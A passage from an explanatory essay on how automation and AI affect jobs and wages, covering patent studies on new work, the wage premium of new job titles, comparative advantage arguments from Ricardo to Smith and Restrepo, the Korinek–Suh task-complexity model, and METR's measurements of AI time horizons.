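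Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained new titles about 1.8% faster over a decade. Automation patents made no clear difference after controlling for augmentation patents. This is a demanding test because both kinds of patent tend to appear in the same occupations.

Growing occupations might attract inventors, though, which would make patents look like the cause of growth. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents to predict patenting two decades later, and measured only the effect of the predicted part. They estimated that 10% more augmentation raised an occupation's employment by 0.36% over a decade, while 10% more automation lowered it by 0.42%.

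The balance seems to have worsened. Between 1940–1980 and 1980–2018, the employment gain from 10% more augmentation fell from 0.52% to 0.28% a decade, while the loss from 10% more automation grew from 0.28% to 0.51%. These estimates are imprecise, and the early loss from automation could easily have been zero. A simpler comparison, without the breakthrough patents, gives firmer evidence that the loss from automation grew, from 0.15% to 0.39%, but shows no increase in the gain from augmentation. Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new to be conclusive, but Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from industry accounts, which contain no patents or job titles.

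### What new work pays

New work matters for pay as well as for the number of jobs. In the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues find that people in new jobs earn about 17% more than other workers. Most of that gap exists because new titles cluster in well-paid occupations. Among similar people in the same detailed occupation, industry and county, the premium is 1.8%. It is 3.8% where technology created the job, as with wind turbine erectors, and 1.0% where it didn't, as with conference planners. (A language model sorted the titles, and its labels agreed with human ones 95% of the time in a sample.)

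The premium is larger for newer jobs. Compared with jobs that existed by 1970, titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 pay nearly 5% more, those from 1980 to 2000 pay 1.6% more, and those from the 1970s pay slightly less. For technology jobs, the premium is over 9% in the newest group and roughly zero in the oldest.

Autor and colleagues think new skills are scarce at first and lose their scarcity value as more people learn them. All these wages date from 2011–2023, so the newest jobs might simply be better jobs that will keep paying well. But the premium is smaller for older titles both in jobs that technology created and in those it didn't, which fits fading scarcity better. The small average premium might also reflect more capable people choosing new work. However, people who held new jobs in 1940 still earned about 1% more in 1950 than similar workers, whether or not they were in new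 work by then, which counts against that explanation. If scarcity explains the premium, one burst of new jobs can't support wages for long, so an economy needs a steady supply of them.

### Has work become more abstract?

Between 1940 and 1980, new work looked much like existing work, and a great deal of it was in factories and offices at middling pay. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new jobs worked in production or clerical occupations. This fits badly with the familiar picture of progress, in which each machine moves people up from handling things to planning and deciding.

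After 1980, people with degrees found new work in professional jobs, and professionals and managers now make up more than four in ten workers in new jobs. For people without degrees, new work shifted from middle-paid factory and office specialities mainly to low-paid personal and health services, with only a modest increase in professional work. Cybersecurity analysts and fingernail technicians both have new jobs far removed from growing food, but only the analyst's job is more abstract than the work it replaced.

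The two branches grew for different reasons. Augmentation patents predict where new titles appeared in technical fields, such as electrical engineering and systems analysis. They do much less to explain new titles among waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses. To account for these, the 2024 study by Autor and colleagues used the changing age of the population to predict what people would buy more of, since the old and the young spend differently. Occupations that served the growing demand gained titles faster. (Those that faced new competition from Chinese imports gained them more slowly, so they lost potential new specialities as well as existing jobs.)

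Among people in new jobs, the share whose job came directly from technology fell from 46% in 1950 to 33% in 2011–2023. Many of the other new jobs came from changes in tastes, incomes and the age of the population, and they often involved caring for or entertaining people.

### Why automation raised one clerk's pay and lowered another's

The split between good and bad jobs also appears among occupations that computers changed but did not eliminate. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. By 2018 the number of accounting clerks had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but their typical hourly pay had risen from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. The number of inventory clerks had nearly tripled, from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay had fallen from $14.30 to $12.43.

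*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) attributes the different outcomes for accounting and inventory clerks to which part of each job computers took over. For accounting clerks, it was mostly the easier part, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining work was solving problems and making decisions, which fewer people can do, so pay rose and employment fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder part, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. That left counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone can do, so more people could enter the job and pay fell.

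The argument assumes that an expert can do all the tasks of a less expert worker but not the reverse, and that a worker has to do every task in the job that machines don't do. If an employer could give the hard problems to a specialist and the filing to someone else, automating the filing wouldn't change who could become an accounting clerk.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations. To avoid relying on anyone's opinion of a job, they measured expertise by the words in its task descriptions. Words that are rare in general English but common in a particular field, such as plumbing or ornithology, indicate specialised knowledge. They compared descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to see which tasks had gone. In occupations that had lost expert tasks, wages fell and employment grew relative to other occupations. The opposite happened in those that had lost inexpert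 tasks.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Each clerk could handle more accounts, and firms may have run out of accounts that needed doing, much as people can eat only so much food. The study's broader result would still hold, since limited demand doesn't explain why the remaining clerks' pay rose.

The number of tasks a machine can do is therefore a poor guide to its effect on wages. Two jobs can lose the same number of tasks, yet wages may rise in one and fall in the other. Autor and Thompson do find that the number of tasks has its own effect, since occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more. Automating the hard part of a job can also help newcomers, who may earn more than they did elsewhere, while hurting the people who spent years learning to do that part.

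### Who lost

The skilled handloom weavers of early nineteenth-century Britain had spent years learning their trade. Autor cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who write that factories wiped out the weavers and the frame knitters, who made stockings and other knitwear in small workshops, fairly quickly after 1815. The factories created jobs but filled many of them with children and unmarried women, whom they could pay very little. By Autor's account, working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. The Luddites, the textile workers who rose up against the machines, were right that the technology would hurt them, despite their reputation for not understanding it.

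The job of telephone operator was itself new work, created when companies built telephone networks, and it became one of the standard office jobs of the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran most of the American network, automated much of that work by installing mechanical switches in one city after another. According to research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross cited in the 2026 paper, the number of operators in a city fell by between 50% and 80% within a decade of the change.

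New work elsewhere doesn't necessarily help the people who lose their jobs. In both 1950 and recent years, workers under 30 were the most likely to hold new jobs and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. More educated people were also more likely to hold new jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that displacement and reinstatement cancelled out for forty years, but this total combines gains and losses that often fell on different people, sometimes in different generations.

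Sometimes new work did reach people who already lived nearby. During the Second World War the US government paid for large factories in places that had little industry. In 1940 the share of workers in new jobs was no different in those counties than in similar ones, but by 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher. People who lived there before the factories came were also more likely than others to have moved into new work. The effect is small compared with an overall share of about 7%, but it shows that public spending can influence where new work appears.

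### Why the new tasks went to people

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes, without explaining why, that people have an advantage in new tasks. This was reasonable for the past two centuries, because machines could do only what somebody had designed them to do. Computers were far more flexible, but they still needed a programmer who knew the rules of the task. When a task is new, often nobody knows the rules yet, but people could start without them and learn by doing.

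Telephone companies needed operators long before they had a machine that could connect calls reliably. By the time AT&T installed its switches, operators had been doing the work for decades and its steps were well understood. Many jobs have followed this course. People worked out how to do something, managers turned it into a procedure, and engineers built a machine to follow it. Workers could stay ahead of automation as long as new tasks kept appearing and took years to automate.

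Autor points out that AI, unlike earlier software, learns from examples and can pick up skills that nobody has written down. That weakens the limit Polanyi described. How far AI can take over new tasks as they appear is a separate question. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention that some new tasks suit machines from the start, but leave such tasks out of their model. In the numerical example, if machines had also done the ten new tasks, the labour share would have stayed at 50%.

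## What comparative advantage does and does not guarantee

Some economists argue that people would still have work even if machines did every new task as soon as it appeared and did all the old ones better than people. A firm looks for the cheapest way to get something done, and the best worker may be too expensive because they are more valuable in other jobs.

The economist David Ricardo set out the principle behind this argument in 1817. In a passage that the Mises Institute reproduces, he describes two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a third at shoes and a fifth at hats. Ricardo suggests that both men gain if the better one makes only shoes and the other makes hats.

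### Carrots and bananas

In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, the economist Hendrickson (2026) gives an example with two growers, Betty and Adam. The table shows how much each can grow by spending all their time on one crop.

| | Carrots | Bananas | Carrots given up per banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betty | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Adam | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Adam with new technology | 80 | 20 | 4 |

At first Betty is better at growing both crops. But she gives up two carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up four, so she has the comparative advantage in bananas and he has it in carrots.

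If Adam and Betty each work alone and divide their time equally between the two crops, together they grow 9 carrots and 3.5 bananas. If Adam grows only carrots and Betty spends nine-tenths of her time on bananas, they grow 9 carrots and 4.5 bananas. The extra banana comes only from dividing the work differently. Both gain if they trade each banana for between two and four carrots. At three, Adam gives up fewer carrots than the four he would forgo by growing a banana himself, and Betty gets more than the two she gave up to grow it.

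Hendrickson then gives Adam a technology that makes him ten times as productive at both crops. Adam is now far better than Betty at growing both, but he still gives up four carrots for each banana he grows, so she should still grow bananas. In Hendrickson's view, people who expect AI to do all the work because it is better at everything are looking at absolute advantage, but opportunity cost determines who does what.

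### When it pays to hire a person

For machines and workers, Hendrickson writes down the condition under which people get a task, j:

w / L(j) < c / A(j)

Here w is the hourly wage and L(j) is how much of the task a person completes in an hour, so the left side is the cost of having a person do one unit of the task. The right side is the same cost for AI, where c is the price of a unit of compute and A(j) is how much of the task AI completes with that unit.

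Suppose people earn $30 an hour and a unit of compute costs $20. In an hour, a person can translate one letter or put up one shelf. With one unit of compute, AI can translate 40 letters or direct a robot to put up two shelves. A translation then costs $30 from a person and 50 cents from the AI, while a shelf costs $30 from a person and $10 from the AI. At these prices, nobody would hire a person for either task.

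If the wage falls below $10, hiring a person to put up shelves becomes cheaper than using the AI, even though the AI is still twice as good at it. People could also get the work back without a pay cut if compute became more expensive. At $70 a unit, the AI would cost $35 a shelf, and a person on $30 an hour would be cheaper.

Hendrickson expects wages and the price of compute to adjust. As AI improves, firms want more compute and fewer workers, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are the cheaper choice for some work. He similarly argues that if Betty and Adam could already grow both crops at a lower opportunity cost than a third grower, Chris, then Chris could still find work by accepting less for it.

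Wages can fall relative to the price of compute and still buy more food and housing, as they would if the price of compute doubled and pay rose by half. But wages can also fall relative to compute because pay collapses. In the example, if compute stayed at $20, people would get translation work back only if the wage fell below 50 cents an hour.

### Smith's case for well-paid work

Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every conceivable task, and thinks that most people could still have well-paid jobs. His essay *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*, which he first published in March 2024, uses the example of a venture capitalist called Marc. Marc types faster than his secretary, but he still hires the secretary, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals. (Smith took the example from a textbook by Greg Mankiw, who had it from Paul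 Samuelson.)

The secretary has a job because there is only one Marc and his time is limited. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, a limit that applies to one producer and not the other. He argues that compute limits AI in the same way, while human brains and muscles don't use it.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. But the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment would forgo $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor takes the appointment, together they produce $2,200. If the AI took the appointment instead, they would produce less than $1,200, because Smith assumes that any other work the doctor could do is worth much less than $200. She therefore keeps her job, even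 though the AI is five times as productive at it.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) applies similar reasoning to radiologists. AI now reads chest X-rays better than they do. But the compute needed to discuss results with one patient could instead be used to read thousands of other scans, so it makes sense to leave the conversation to the radiologist.

Smith expects people to be well paid as well as employed, because AI would make their customers far richer than today's. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He presents this outcome as possible, and perhaps likely, but not guaranteed.

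### If compute becomes plentiful

The doctor keeps her $200 appointments only while the AI has $2,000 engineering work to do. With more compute, firms would finish the most valuable engineering projects and move on to less valuable ones. Using the AI for an appointment would then cost the value of the next engineering job, which could be much less than $2,000.

Suppose that compute becomes so plentiful that an AI appointment costs $50, and that a human doctor's appointment is worth a fifth as much as the AI one. The human doctor can then charge at most $10, because at any higher price patients would get more care per dollar from the AI.

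| Cost of an AI appointment | Most a human doctor can charge |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 |

In the top row, nobody uses AI for medicine because it costs more than it is worth to the patient. In the bottom row, the human doctor is as good as before, and she still has the comparative advantage in medicine if her other skills are further behind the AI's. Her fee has still fallen by 95%, because the AI became cheaper.

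This calculation assumes that human and AI care differ only in amount, so that five human appointments are as good as one with the AI. Patients who particularly want to see a person might pay much more than $10. But the assumption can also overstate how well the human doctor can compete. A patient who needs only one appointment gains $950 by paying $50 for the AI, and would gain only $200 from a free human appointment, so that patient would choose the AI whatever the doctor charged.

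Smith argues that no amount of abundance can make comparative advantage irrelevant, even if compute becomes very cheap. He reasons that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of putting AI on a minor job keeps rising.

He is right that compute will have some price as long as people have to choose between uses for it. But greater demand doesn't necessarily make that price high. A growing city needs more and more water, yet a litre from the tap costs almost nothing if the supply has grown too. The price of compute will rise or fall depending on whether demand or supply grows faster. Econlib accepts that wages would suffer if compute became cheap enough, but argues that physical limits on chips and growing demand will keep it scarce.

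### Why AI differs from a busy executive

Marc hires a secretary because he can't copy himself, but a firm with an AI as good as Marc can run another copy of it instead of hiring a secretary.

Suppose an hour of Marc's deal-making is worth $2,000, and a typist who is half as fast as he is charges $30 an hour. Every hour Marc spends typing costs the firm $2,000, so it is better off paying the typist $60 to do the same work in two hours. Now suppose the firm can run AI copies of Marc for $5 an hour. One copy can make deals while another types, and the typist would have to charge less than $2.50 an hour to compete. The copies are no better at typing than Marc was, but using one to type no longer means giving up a deal.

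Commenters on *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025), a blog post about AI and wages, have made a similar objection. One estimated that it takes about twenty years and $300,000 to produce a new human worker, and about twenty minutes to start a new AI one. Each copy still needs compute, so copying doesn't remove Smith's limit altogether. But firms can relax that limit by buying more chips, while Marc's working day is fixed.

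*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a small model to show how AI affects the rewards for skill. It measures all pay in units of the cost of running one AI copy. Before AI arrives, six human coders each earn 1.49, about six times the 0.25 they could get outside the industry. They earn this premium because they are scarce: buyers want far more than six coders can produce, and nobody can train more coders quickly. Firms can run as many copies of an AI agent as they like at a cost of 1 each, so the AI's skills can't earn a scarcity premium.

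The same model gives a reason for optimism, because people differ from one another in ways that copies of an AI don't. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has an overall competence of only 1.8 alone, because the weaker skill limits the stronger one. A writer with the opposite scores also gets 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each gets 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would be more competent than either of them alone but less competent than the team. This advantage depends on some people being better than the AI at something, and the paper also covers the case of an AI that exceeds everyone at both tasks.

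David Oks, quoted in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, also emphasises teams. His test is whether adding a person can raise output above what AI could produce alone, which could be true even if the AI were better at every task. This is a sensible test of whether people can still contribute, but not of how much, since a worker who adds one cent an hour would pass it.

### A trading partner too large to specialise

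Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle doesn't require AI to specialise in its best work and leave the rest to people. Popular accounts of comparative advantage often describe AI doing this, as when Smith's AI leaves medicine to the doctor. In the standard example of two countries trading two goods, at least one country specialises, but the other may not. If one country is very large, it makes both goods, and its own costs determine their relative price.

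In Restrepo's model, AI is like a very large country that keeps growing. If AI did half of the economy's essential work and people did the other half, AI's half would expand with the supply of compute while the human half stayed the same size. The human half would then hold back growth, so it would make sense to use AI there too. Restrepo calls work *bottleneck work* if it must expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing, and finds that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. People may do the same work alongside AI, and some work that growth doesn't depend on may stay entirely with people.

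The carrot and banana example shows how this affects pay. Suppose that after Adam gets his new technology, he and Betty want more than the five bananas she can grow, so he grows some too. Nobody will then pay more than four carrots for a banana, because Adam gives up four carrots to grow one. Betty's five bananas are therefore worth 20 carrots, which is more than she would have earned when bananas sold for three carrots, so Adam's progress has helped her.

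Betty gains nothing from Adam's further growth. If he becomes ten times as productive again at both crops, he still gives up four carrots for each banana he grows, and she still earns 20. She is no poorer than before, but her share of their combined income falls from 20% to about 2%. This is why labour's share of income falls toward zero in Restrepo's model, where a person's work is worth at most the compute needed to replace it.

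Betty can also become poorer. Suppose Adam gets better only at growing bananas, and can now grow either 80 carrots or 80 bananas. He gives up one carrot for each banana he grows, so Betty's five bananas are worth only five carrots. Her comparative advantage is now in carrots, so she switches to growing them and earns ten. She always has work, and it is always the work where she has a comparative advantage, but her income has halved.

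### No floor under wages

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that comparative advantage sets no lower limit on wages, so they could fall too low to buy enough food. The principle shows that people do better by specialising and trading than by producing everything for themselves, but not that they can live on what they earn. Somebody can always "create" a job by agreeing to work for almost nothing, though such a job would not make up for losing a good one.

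Betty's income can't fall below ten carrots, because she can grow that many without trading with anyone. But this minimum depends on having land to grow them on. An accountant in a rented flat has no field, so she might earn almost nothing working for herself, and trade would only have to leave her better off than that. Ricardo's principle guarantees only that she gains relative to not trading with AI, but she will compare her new wage with her old one. Much of her old income came from clients who can now buy the same service from a machine.

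Barnett illustrates the danger with a simple formula for the economy's output, Y = A·LᵃKᵇ. The capital letters mean the same as in Korinek's formula, while a and b measure how much output responds to labour and to capital. AI that can fully replace workers adds to L. If a is 0.6, ten times as much labour working with the same buildings and equipment would cut the wage by about 60%. Barnett expects capital and technology to grow too, and thinks it plausible that wages would keep rising for many years after AGI. He predicts that they will eventually fall because resources such as land and energy are scarce.

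*What About The Horses?* replies that Barnett's formula treats AI and people as perfect substitutes. This would mean that an AI that does the work of ten software engineers could also do the work of exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks this is unlikely, since even workers with degrees are far from perfect substitutes for workers without them. If AI is a thousand times better than people at some tasks and only twice as good at others, a person who does a task where AI's advantage is small frees AI to do one where its advantage is large. More AI therefore raises the amount an extra worker adds to physical output.

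Tabarrok concedes that wages might fall anyway. AI could make what people produce so abundant that its price drops by more than their productivity rises. Restrepo's limit on pay also doesn't depend on perfect substitution, since in his model the compute needed to replace a person varies by type of work. Adam with his first new technology is an imperfect substitute for Betty too, because he is eight times as good as she is at carrots but only four times as good at bananas. The price he sets still limits her to 20 carrots.

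Tabarrok also changed his mind about the historical evidence. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), he had argued that low-skilled workers already compete with huge numbers of more capable people. Population growth and better transport and communications had greatly enlarged the labour market over three centuries, yet low-skilled workers' incomes had risen, which he attributed to comparative advantage. A month later he wrote that technological progress and capital accumulation explained most of the rise. His case for high wages now rests mainly on the expectation that AI will speed up both and that its owners will spend their new income on things people can produce.

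### More tasks and dearer compute

The two-person example has only two crops, but people in a real economy keep finding new kinds of work. Hendrickson argues that a society made richer by AI would divide existing tasks more finely and create new goods that require new tasks. Falling wages would help by giving people a reason to look for new uses for labour. He adds that firms can't create unlimited AI workers to do all these tasks, because each one needs compute and adds to the demand that pushes up the price of compute.

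New tasks would raise wages if AI's lead over people were smaller in them than in existing work. In the earlier example, the most a person could charge was $10 an hour, for putting up shelves, because the AI was only twice as good at that. Adding tasks at which the AI was fifty times as good wouldn't raise that maximum, however many there were. Adding one at which the two were equally good would raise it to $20, provided there was enough of that work for everyone who wanted it.

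The effect on compute prices could be strong for as long as it takes to build more chip factories and power stations. After that, its strength depends on how expensive they are to build. If high compute prices lead firms to build so many data centres that prices fall again, workers get only a temporary reprieve.

Hendrickson accepts that a comparative advantage would be "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if wages fell to subsistence. He therefore asks whether it would be more profitable for firms to invest in automation or in new tasks for people, a question that can't be answered with Ricardo's principle.

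### A limit that applies only to AI

When Smith republished *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* in 2026, he clarified that his argument depends on limits on the total amount of AI that don't also apply to people, such as limits on compute or legal restrictions on how much energy and land data centres can use. He supports some restrictions of this kind. Many readers had taken the original to mean that people will definitely have well-paid jobs, however good AI gets.

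Smith had already said much of this in a March 2024 e-mail exchange with the writer Steve Newman. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked why someone who cared only about material wealth would employ people at all, since the resources that feed and house them could go into chip factories and the extra AI would soon pay for itself. Smith replied that comparative advantage protects people only if something prevents resources from being diverted in this way, and that whether anything does is a technological question.

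One candidate is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years. Smith cites it as a sign that turning energy into compute is difficult. Newman answered, and Smith agreed, that rising costs per factory wouldn't stop the world from building more of them, and that firms could keep building the previous generation if the next one became unaffordable.

Smith and Newman also agreed that there should be plenty of work for people if a natural limit held back the supply of AI, or if governments limited the energy going to data centres. Governments could instead share out wealth so that people didn't need jobs. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills completely. Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit.

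The clarification makes Smith's claim narrower than his earlier reply about cheap compute suggests. The supply of compute will always be finite, which is enough to create an opportunity cost, but people will earn good wages only if that supply is also hard to expand. A trillion AI workers is still a finite number, but if another one costs a few cents an hour, a person who does the same work more slowly will earn even less.

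### Having work and being paid for it

If AI is better than people at everything but still costs something to run, there will be a wage at which it makes sense to hire a person who can produce something useful. The objections to Smith's argument do not refute this result. AI's being better at every task would therefore not, by itself, leave people with nothing to do.

Even the result about work assumes that wages can fall as far as necessary and that employing someone costs nothing beyond the wage. Suppose a worker produces $10 of value an hour, but training him, supervising him and correcting his mistakes costs $15 an hour. No employer would take him on even for free. A commenter on *What About The Horses?* similarly wrote that an extra human "will only get in the way". Even without those costs, a minimum wage of $12 would keep him out of work. People with savings or a pension might also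 turn down such low pay, leaving them without jobs but not necessarily in hardship.

The work left to people might also not last long enough to build a career on. Smith worries that AI could take over medicine for ten years and then be shifted to more valuable work, leaving medicine to people again. By then, medical schools would have shrunk and few people would know how to be doctors.

Pay depends on facts that Ricardo's principle takes as given, above all the price of compute and how much of it AI needs to match a person. If an AI needs $2,000 of compute to handle a medical appointment, the principle is consistent with a human doctor charging $200. If the AI needs only $50 of compute, the principle is consistent with the doctor charging $10, and she may still have a full day of patients.

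## Whether harder work could run out

The doctor's fee fell to $10 because AI could do her job cheaply. She would be in a much stronger position if she could move to work that AI can't do at any price. When machines took over tasks in the past, people found others that machines couldn't do, and many expect people to keep finding them by moving to more complex work. Whether they can depends on how many harder tasks there are and how soon AI can do them.

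### Ranking tasks by difficulty

Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. An economist teaching a class, for example, recalls theories, prepares slides and notices from the students' faces that they are lost. A task's complexity is the amount of computation a machine needs to do it, which may have little to do with how hard people find it. Children spend years learning arithmetic, but a computer can add two numbers in a single operation. Walking over rough ground takes a great deal of computation, even though children do it without thinking. Gardening could therefore be more complex than accounting in this sense.

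In the model, new jobs are only new combinations of these tasks. The job of prompt engineer appeared with chatbots, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People already did all of those things, so an AI that could do each of them could do the new job too.

This leaves out the difficulty of putting the parts together. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. It can master the small tasks and still fail at the whole job, at least until it can notice and correct its own errors.

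### Why wages can fall before machines can do everything

In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. That level rises as computing improves. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another, just as extra bricklaying doesn't make up for a missing roof. Firms must also build the machines, so being able to automate more tasks is of little use without enough capital.

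The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy where machines can do ten times as much work as people. The wage and output both start at 1.

| Tasks automated | Machine work per automated task | Human work per remaining task | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 83% | 12 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

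When machines do half the tasks, each automated task gets ten times as much work as each human one. The human tasks limit total output, so an extra worker is very valuable. Further automation helps workers at first, because they can concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each. But eventually people crowd into so few tasks that those tasks no longer limit output. An extra worker then adds no more output than an extra machine, and earns no more.

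The wage falls by about 85% as automation rises from 83% to 91% of tasks, even though the remaining 9% still need a person. Protecting wages therefore requires enough work that only people can do to keep most people busy.

More capital postpones the fall in wages. If machines could do a hundred times as much work as people, labour would stay scarce until machines had taken over 99% of tasks. Wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation, because automation pushes people into fewer tasks and investment makes their labour scarce again.

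### When wages rise forever and when they collapse

Suppose that there is no hardest task. Korinek and Suh describe this case with a Pareto distribution, a curve whose tail gets thinner but never ends, so that the share of tasks left to people shrinks by the same percentage every year. They call that percentage λg, where g is the speed at which the frontier rises and λ is larger when the tail is thinner. Wages grow forever if

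λg < (A − ρ − δ) / η

The right-hand side is the long-run growth rate of capital. It is higher when capital is more productive (A), and lower when people are more impatient to consume (ρ), machines wear out faster (δ), or people care more about keeping their consumption steady (η).

With the values in the paper, capital grows by 18% a year. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year, roughly as they have over the past century. Faster automation raises wage growth until the share shrinks by 9% a year. If the share shrinks faster than that, investment can't keep up and wages grow more slowly. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages end up equal to what a machine earns.

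No economy has grown by 18% a year for long, so these thresholds aren't forecasts. But the condition shows that an endless supply of harder tasks isn't enough to protect wages, because a tail that is thick enough when AI improves slowly can be too thin when it improves quickly.

If there is a hardest task that people can do, the frontier eventually reaches it, and wages collapse to what a machine earns, however much people have saved and invested. Korinek and Suh simulate this using the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. In the five-year case, wages collapse after about three years. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover in about the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

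The tail of harder tasks can't be endless, because a brain can carry out only so much computation in a lifetime. Human work could still seem endless if the hardest tasks were far beyond the automation frontier, or if laws and customs kept some tasks for people. Machines also take over too easily in the model, where a task just below the frontier needs no more capital than the simplest one. In an extension of the model, people keep newly automatable work until firms have built enough chips to do it.

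Another extension gives each worker a limit on how complex a task they can do. As the frontier rises, fewer and fewer people earn higher and higher wages, while everyone else's wage equals the cost of using a machine instead. Harder work would be little help to a 55-year-old bookkeeper if only a few mathematicians could do it.

### How far the frontier has moved

No one has measured what share of human work AI can do, so the evidence is indirect. The best-known series of measurements comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an AI's *time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. An AI with a ten-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours, though the AI may take a different amount of time.

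The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and the answers can be checked automatically.

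The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The length is also uncertain because very long tasks are rare. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

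Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The recent gains are more impressive as a result, because they came in the range where longer tasks are harder.

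METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR tried too few of these tasks to tell how quickly the gap is closing.

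Ordinary work may be harder for AI than tests are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length of task that AI could complete was 33 times the figure inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure inside Google. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the gap might exist because employees asked for things nobody could have done. Real requests also tend to be vague, and colleagues know things about a project that nobody has written down.

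OpenAI's GDPval test covers a wider range of occupations. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers, wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts compared the AI's answers with a professional's without knowing which was which. By December 2025, these experts rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's in about 71% of comparisons. The test shows that AI can produce a good legal brief or care plan when someone gives it the relevant files and tells it what to produce. It doesn't test whether AI can find the files, persuade a reluctant client or deal with the consequences.

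Mathematics shows how far AI can get with problems that very few people could attempt. OpenAI announced in *the work now within reach* that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. If people were supposed to stay ahead of AI by doing ever harder intellectual work, research mathematics should have been among the last fields it reached. But mathematics differs from most jobs in that its famous problems are stated exactly and a proof is either right or wrong.

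METR's tasks, GDPval and mathematical proofs all leave out physical work. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have people guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Robots may have improved a good deal since then, but 1X was still arranging human help with housework only a year before AI solved Navier–Stokes. It makes sense for housework to be automated after mathematics if complexity means the computation a machine needs. In that case, people who stay ahead of the frontier may do so in kitchens and on building sites rather than in laboratories.

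### What uneven abilities do to pay

AI that is very good at some things and poor at others leaves people something to add. Whether workers lose when AI improves at the things it does badly depends on how people and AI work together, as Ide and Talamàs (2026) show in *The Turing Valley*.

In the model, solving a problem takes two kinds of knowledge, and AI is better than people at one and worse at the other. Firms can have AI work through problems and pass the ones it can't solve to a person, whose time is scarce. The person's pay then depends on the share of those problems she can help with.

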